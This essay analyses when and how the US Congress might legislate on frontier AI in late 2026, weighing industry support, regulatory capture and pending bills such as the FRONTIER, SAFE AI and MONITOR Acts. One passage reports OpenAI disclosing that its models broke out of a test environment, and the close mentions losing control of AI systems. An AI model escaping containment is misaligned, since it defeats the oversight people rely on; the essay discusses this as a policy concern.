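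For most of the time since 2023, the leading companies have not supported binding rules together. They came closest in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both backed compulsory audits but disagreed about which bill should require them.

Congress has not acted on any of their requests. California's SB 53 became law 2 years and 2 months after Amodei's testimony, but it required the companies to publish documents, whereas he had asked for tests.

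Just over a year after Newsom signed SB 53, Anthropic was circulating a federal bill that would displace it. Among the older industries, the quickest attack on a law by a body that had asked for it came after about eight years. The comparison is harsh on Anthropic if its bill would do more for safety than the state law. The draft's compulsory testing is evidence that it would, but the draft also lets testers certify themselves, which counts against it.

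## What do these cases imply for the timing of frontier AI legislation?

In early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported compulsory audits, and Congress had bills that would require them. While Congress waits, lawmakers learn more about what AI does, but the companies gain power to stop a law they dislike. The case for acting soon depends on the companies' added power mattering more than what lawmakers learn.

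### Callander's race

Callander describes the regulation of a new industry as a race between lawmakers, who are learning which rules they need, and companies, which are gaining the political power to block those rules. The same growth helps both, because people can discover most of a technology's effects on society only by using it, and wider use means a larger, more powerful industry. Lawmakers can regulate an old, stable technology before its industry grows strong because they already know what the rules should be, but they don't yet know this for AI.

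An industry's political power depends on more than its sales. Callander lists four sources: how many votes the industry and its suppliers account for, how sympathetic the public is, how much money the industry has, and where its voters live. The frontier AI companies have a lot of money, but much of the public is worried about their products, and OpenAI and Anthropic employ few people for their size.

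Delay can also narrow the range of methods companies use. The first companies to gain political influence can lobby for technical standards that suit their own methods, and later companies may copy those methods to avoid rules that put them at a disadvantage. Callander uses this to argue for acting quickly, but a law written too early could have the same effect, since legislators would have only today's models in mind.

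Callander offers two remedies. The first is to have an independent agency regulate AI, which would help keep market power from turning into political power because companies could overrule the agency only by getting a new law through Congress. A new agency that deals only with AI would be harder to capture than an old one. Failing that, Congress could assign AI to one existing agency in advance, so that companies cannot choose the friendliest regulator. Callander asks how different finance might look if the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had existed before the lending abuses of the 2000s instead of after them.

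The other remedy is to keep money, jobs and public sympathy from concentrating in the same firms. For example, lawmakers could separate the companies that build models from those that sell applications. A divided industry would lobby less effectively, and rivals competing for lawmakers' attention might reveal what they know about the technology.

Past cases are not very encouraging about either remedy. The Civil Aeronautics Board was independent, but it kept new airlines out for decades. Crypto firms disagreed publicly in January 2026, but Coinbase's objection alone was enough to postpone a committee vote. Callander also cites work with H. Li which found that it is harder to get information from companies when they compete more. Breaking up the industry might therefore weaken its lobbying but also make it harder to get information from.

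### What lawmakers could learn by waiting

The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, society can change a technology easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the technology is so widely used that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised governments to prefer choices that they could later reverse at low cost, rather than to wait.

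Two economic models from 2024 address the related question of how fast society should adopt a technology that may be dangerous. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman favour gradual adoption while society learns about the risks. In Callander's summary of their argument, if people can learn about the harms in a laboratory, they should do so before the industry grows. Joshua Gans assumes that people learn by using the technology, so it can be right to let the industry grow despite the risks, or even to speed it up so that problems appear sooner. The case for speed is stronger if society can withdraw the technology afterwards.

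Neither model supports going without a law. Gradual adoption needs a rule or a tax to slow companies down. Gans's case for speed is strongest when someone can still stop the technology, and Callander argues that this ability shrinks as the industry grows. Anyone persuaded by Gans should therefore want Congress to act now to create the power to withdraw a dangerous model, even if it leaves most other rules until later.

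The choice also depends on how bad a badly designed law would be. In this invented example, a good law is worth 100 and no law is worth 0. If Congress tries now, it has a 50% chance of passing a law, and a law it passes has a 40% chance of being good. If it waits three years, it will know more, and the chance that its law is good rises to 80%.

| Value of a badly designed law | Value of trying now | Value of a law passed in three years | Chance of passing a law in three years that would justify waiting |
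|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 32 | 88 | Above 36% |
| 70, because an agency can correct it | 41 | 94 | Above 44% |
| −20, because it does more harm than good | 14 | 76 | Above 18% |

In the first row, a law passed now is worth 64 on average (40% of 100 plus 60% of 40), and halving that for the chance of failure gives 32. Waiting is better only if Congress would still have more than a 36% chance of passing a law in three years. Waiting is harder to justify if an agency can correct mistakes, and much easier if a bad law is worse than none, as Dickinson fears.

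The example leaves out two reasons to try now. AI may do harm during the three years, and Congress can try again if its first attempt fails. But lawmakers who rush may settle for a weak law and then consider the issue settled.

### Would a law that companies accept be a weak one?

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024 about how the industry influences American AI policy. The experts included congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed them a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

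| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Managing the information officials receive | 9 |
| The status of industry figures | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most interviewees feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. They worried less about strict rules that keep out newcomers, which were Stigler's main subject. Most did not think American AI policy had already been captured. The sample was small. The interviews also took place before California's SB 1047 and the large election spending of 2026, so the answers might be gloomier now.

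The interviews are a reason for lawmakers to read an agreed bill closely, but a poor reason to delay it, because delay would mean no regulation, which is one of the outcomes the experts feared.

One interviewee said companies had tried to weaken the European Union's AI Act by raising the amount of computing power at which a model counts as advanced. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, has a similar weakness. The regulator could raise the bill's threshold of 10^26 computing operations but could not lower it. This clause would help companies whether or not they lobbied for it, because if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models would fall outside the law until Congress amended it.

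### Does Congress need the companies' consent?

Congress has sometimes passed safety laws over an industry's objections after the public became alarmed. Makers of patent medicines and cosmetics helped stall a stronger food and drug bill introduced in 1933. In the autumn of 1937, a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than a hundred Americans, many of them children. In June 1938, President Roosevelt signed a law that required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

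The public is uneasy about AI as well. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) cite a poll for their newsletter, *Transformer*, in which voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown. Congress also had a bill ready when an incident occurred. Two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, six House members introduced the FRONTIER Act (Office of Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). They could act quickly because they had spent seven weeks revising an earlier draft. A statement from Lori Trahan's office cited the breakout as the kind of incident the bill would bring into the open.

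But the bill was still not law in December, and alarm over the East Palestine derailment did not produce a rail safety law either, perhaps partly because nobody died. An industry can also block most bills by persuading only 41 senators. Company support is not enough to pass a bill, as Coinbase found in September, but it removes one reason for those senators to vote no. Congress can probably pass a law without that support just after a disaster that kills people, but relying on this means accepting that the disaster will happen first.

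### The bills before Congress in December 2026

Hashim and colleagues counted three serious frontier AI bills as of 4 December. Trahan had published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had released a draft of the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

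| | FRONTIER Act, July | FRONTIER Act, November outline | SAFE AI Act draft | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines models or developers | Private bodies with a government licence | Private bodies | Government evaluators inside the companies | Private bodies |
| Main power over models | Emergency orders | Government can block dangerous models | Government can block a release that fails its standards | No release without approval |
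| Stricter state laws | Overridden on transparency, audits and incident reports | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |
| Sponsors | Both parties | Trahan, a Democrat | Two Democrats and a Republican | Schiff, a Democrat |

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest on the subject that worried Amodei and Altman in November. It would let the government limit how fast a developer's models improve and would require human oversight of AI research, a requirement that could in effect prohibit fully automated research. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement resembles both the licence that Altman requested in 2023 and the government approval he called disastrous in 2025.

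The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have taken effect in stages. The Secretary of Commerce could have issued emergency orders as soon as the bill became law. The regulator would have had 180 days to write the main rules. The largest developers would have had a year to publish a safety framework, hire an auditor and register. Only companies with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the previous three years would also have needed a licensed private body to judge whether their precautions were adequate. That duty would have begun a year after the regulator licensed the first body able to take on the work.

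An emergency order could have suspended a model's release, development or use inside the company. A provisional order would have lapsed after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding of imminent catastrophic risk. In return, no federal official, including the president, could have restricted a model on those grounds in any other way. That limit gave companies a reason to want the bill, because it would have protected them from improvised restrictions like those officials imposed in the summer of 2026. It would also have left the government with no other route if the Secretary refused to act.

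Under the SAFE AI Act, emergency orders would be available almost immediately, but most other measures would wait 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem. If Congress passed the act on 1 July 2027, most of its duties would begin on 1 January 2029, less than three weeks before a new president takes office. The new administration would then decide how hard to enforce rules written by the previous one. The chemicals law of 2016 had a similar start, and the EPA under the next president wrote procedures that suited the industry.

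The bills' treatment of state law changed quickly. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a June draft that would have overridden state laws for only three years. By July the override was narrower but had no end date. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) named the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the override's targets. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the override and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. By December none of the three bills would override stronger state laws. Companies have wanted such an override more often than any other concession in exchange for federal duties, so the bills are now a harder test of their support.

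Like the crypto bill, these bills will lapse if they do not pass by 3 January 2027. Their sponsors can reintroduce them in the Democratic Congress that follows, where a strict bill will have a better chance of reaching the floor. It will still need Republican votes in the Senate and the signature of President Trump, who has preferred voluntary commitments. Obernolte and Trahan argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that only a law written by both parties would survive changes of Congress and administration. Obernolte, a Republican, had not joined the revised bill by December, though Trahan said they were still talking.

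### Making a law outlast its support

If industry support may end within a few years, lawmakers can write a statute that depends on it less. The available methods have all been used in other fields, and none is reliable alone.

A law can set duties now that take effect only when a measurable event triggers them. The Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 sorted smoggy areas into classes with different deadlines, and an area that misses its deadline moves into a stricter class without a new vote in Congress. The EPA still has to declare that the area missed it, and campaigners have had to sue the agency for being slow to do so. The trigger in the July version of the FRONTIER Act was riskier, because the duty on the largest developers would never have begun if the regulator never licensed a suitable private body. A trigger works better when it depends on a company's own size or test results.

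**Expiry dates** force Congress to revisit a law, which is useful if the first version was a guess. But the side that benefits from the law then has to win a second time. The expiry of the EPA's fees in 2026 gave chemical makers an opening to seek amendments, and Roll Call reports that political objections to an agency held up long-term renewal of a 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks.

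The effect of an expiry date depends on which part of the law expires. If the duties expire, companies can wait for them to end. If only the override of state law expires, as in the June draft, companies have to return to Congress and offer something for its renewal, which would preserve one of the main reasons for their support. Of the expiry dates Congress could choose, only this one puts the burden of seeking renewal on the industry.

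A federal floor, such as the Clean Water Act's, lets states set stricter rules even if the federal regulator is weak. State action can also revive an industry's interest in federal rules, as state limits on HFCs did for equipment makers. A floor wins less company support at the start, since companies value a ceiling more. But it probably keeps more of that support later, because the threat of state law remains.

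**Funding outside the yearly budget.** The CFPB gets its money from the Federal Reserve, so an industry cannot cut off its funding through Congress's annual spending bills. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. But in early 2025 an acting director halted most of the bureau's work and declined to ask for more money, and Congress then nearly halved the maximum it could draw. Protected funding therefore shields a regulator from slow industry pressure, but much less well from a hostile president. The fees in the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have offered even less protection. They covered only the cost of registering developers, so licensing and emergency orders would have depended on the annual budget.

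**Early compliance spending.** Makers of refrigeration equipment defended the HFC rules in 2026 after paying for new production lines. An AI law could try to build similar support by first requiring large one-off investments, such as secure facilities for storing models. Audits would do less to build support, because companies pay for them again every year. The White House has already given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. Once developers have hired auditors, a law requiring them will cost those developers little extra and will bind any rival that has not hired one. The SAFE AI Act's 18-month wait could have the opposite effect, because it gives companies time to lobby before they have spent anything.

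These methods also conflict. A floor and early spending make a law expensive for companies when its sponsors need votes. A distant start date makes the law easier to pass but also easier to undo. The sponsors' best compromise is probably to have the emergency powers and one-off investment requirements take effect at once and to phase in the recurring duties.

### How AI differs from the older industries

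AI changes much faster than aircraft or chemicals did. Monsanto lost interest in strict rules as its first products neared the market, and a frontier company reaches that point with every major release, several times a year. This may be why OpenAI's first period of support ended after little more than a year. Lawmakers can also learn more from a year of waiting than they could have in the chemical industry, where evidence of harm could take decades to appear, but rules based on that evidence go out of date sooner. The speed of AI progress therefore supports passing a law that an agency can update more than it supports either acting at once or waiting.

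The small number of frontier developers also has mixed effects. By Stigler's reasoning about compact groups, a handful of rich companies should be formidable opponents of regulation. But a regulator can supervise a handful of companies closely, and most small firms would have no new costs to object to. In the chemical industry, small makers were among the doubters from the start. Support is also more fragile when so few companies provide it. If either OpenAI or Anthropic changed its mind, half of the present support for compulsory audits would disappear.

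Foreign competition makes support for a purely American law less likely to last, as Kennard's model predicts and as OpenAI's use of DeepSeek's success in 2025 suggests. Aircraft makers largely avoided this problem because an American certificate was valuable abroad, and DuPont did because the limits on CFCs were international. Congress could apply the same duties to foreign models sold in the United States, but it would struggle to enforce them on models that anyone can download. Company support may therefore depend partly on whether other governments adopt similar rules.

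Finally, the possible harm is greater. Aviation regulators improved their rules after crashes that killed hundreds of people, and the industry survived each one. The FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, but some of the dangers that AI companies describe, such as losing control of their systems, might be irreversible, which would leave no chance to learn from the first accident. That possibility is the strongest reason to create emergency powers before lawmakers know exactly how they will need to use them. It is a weaker reason to write detailed technical rules now, because a mistaken rule could lead the public to believe the danger had been dealt with.
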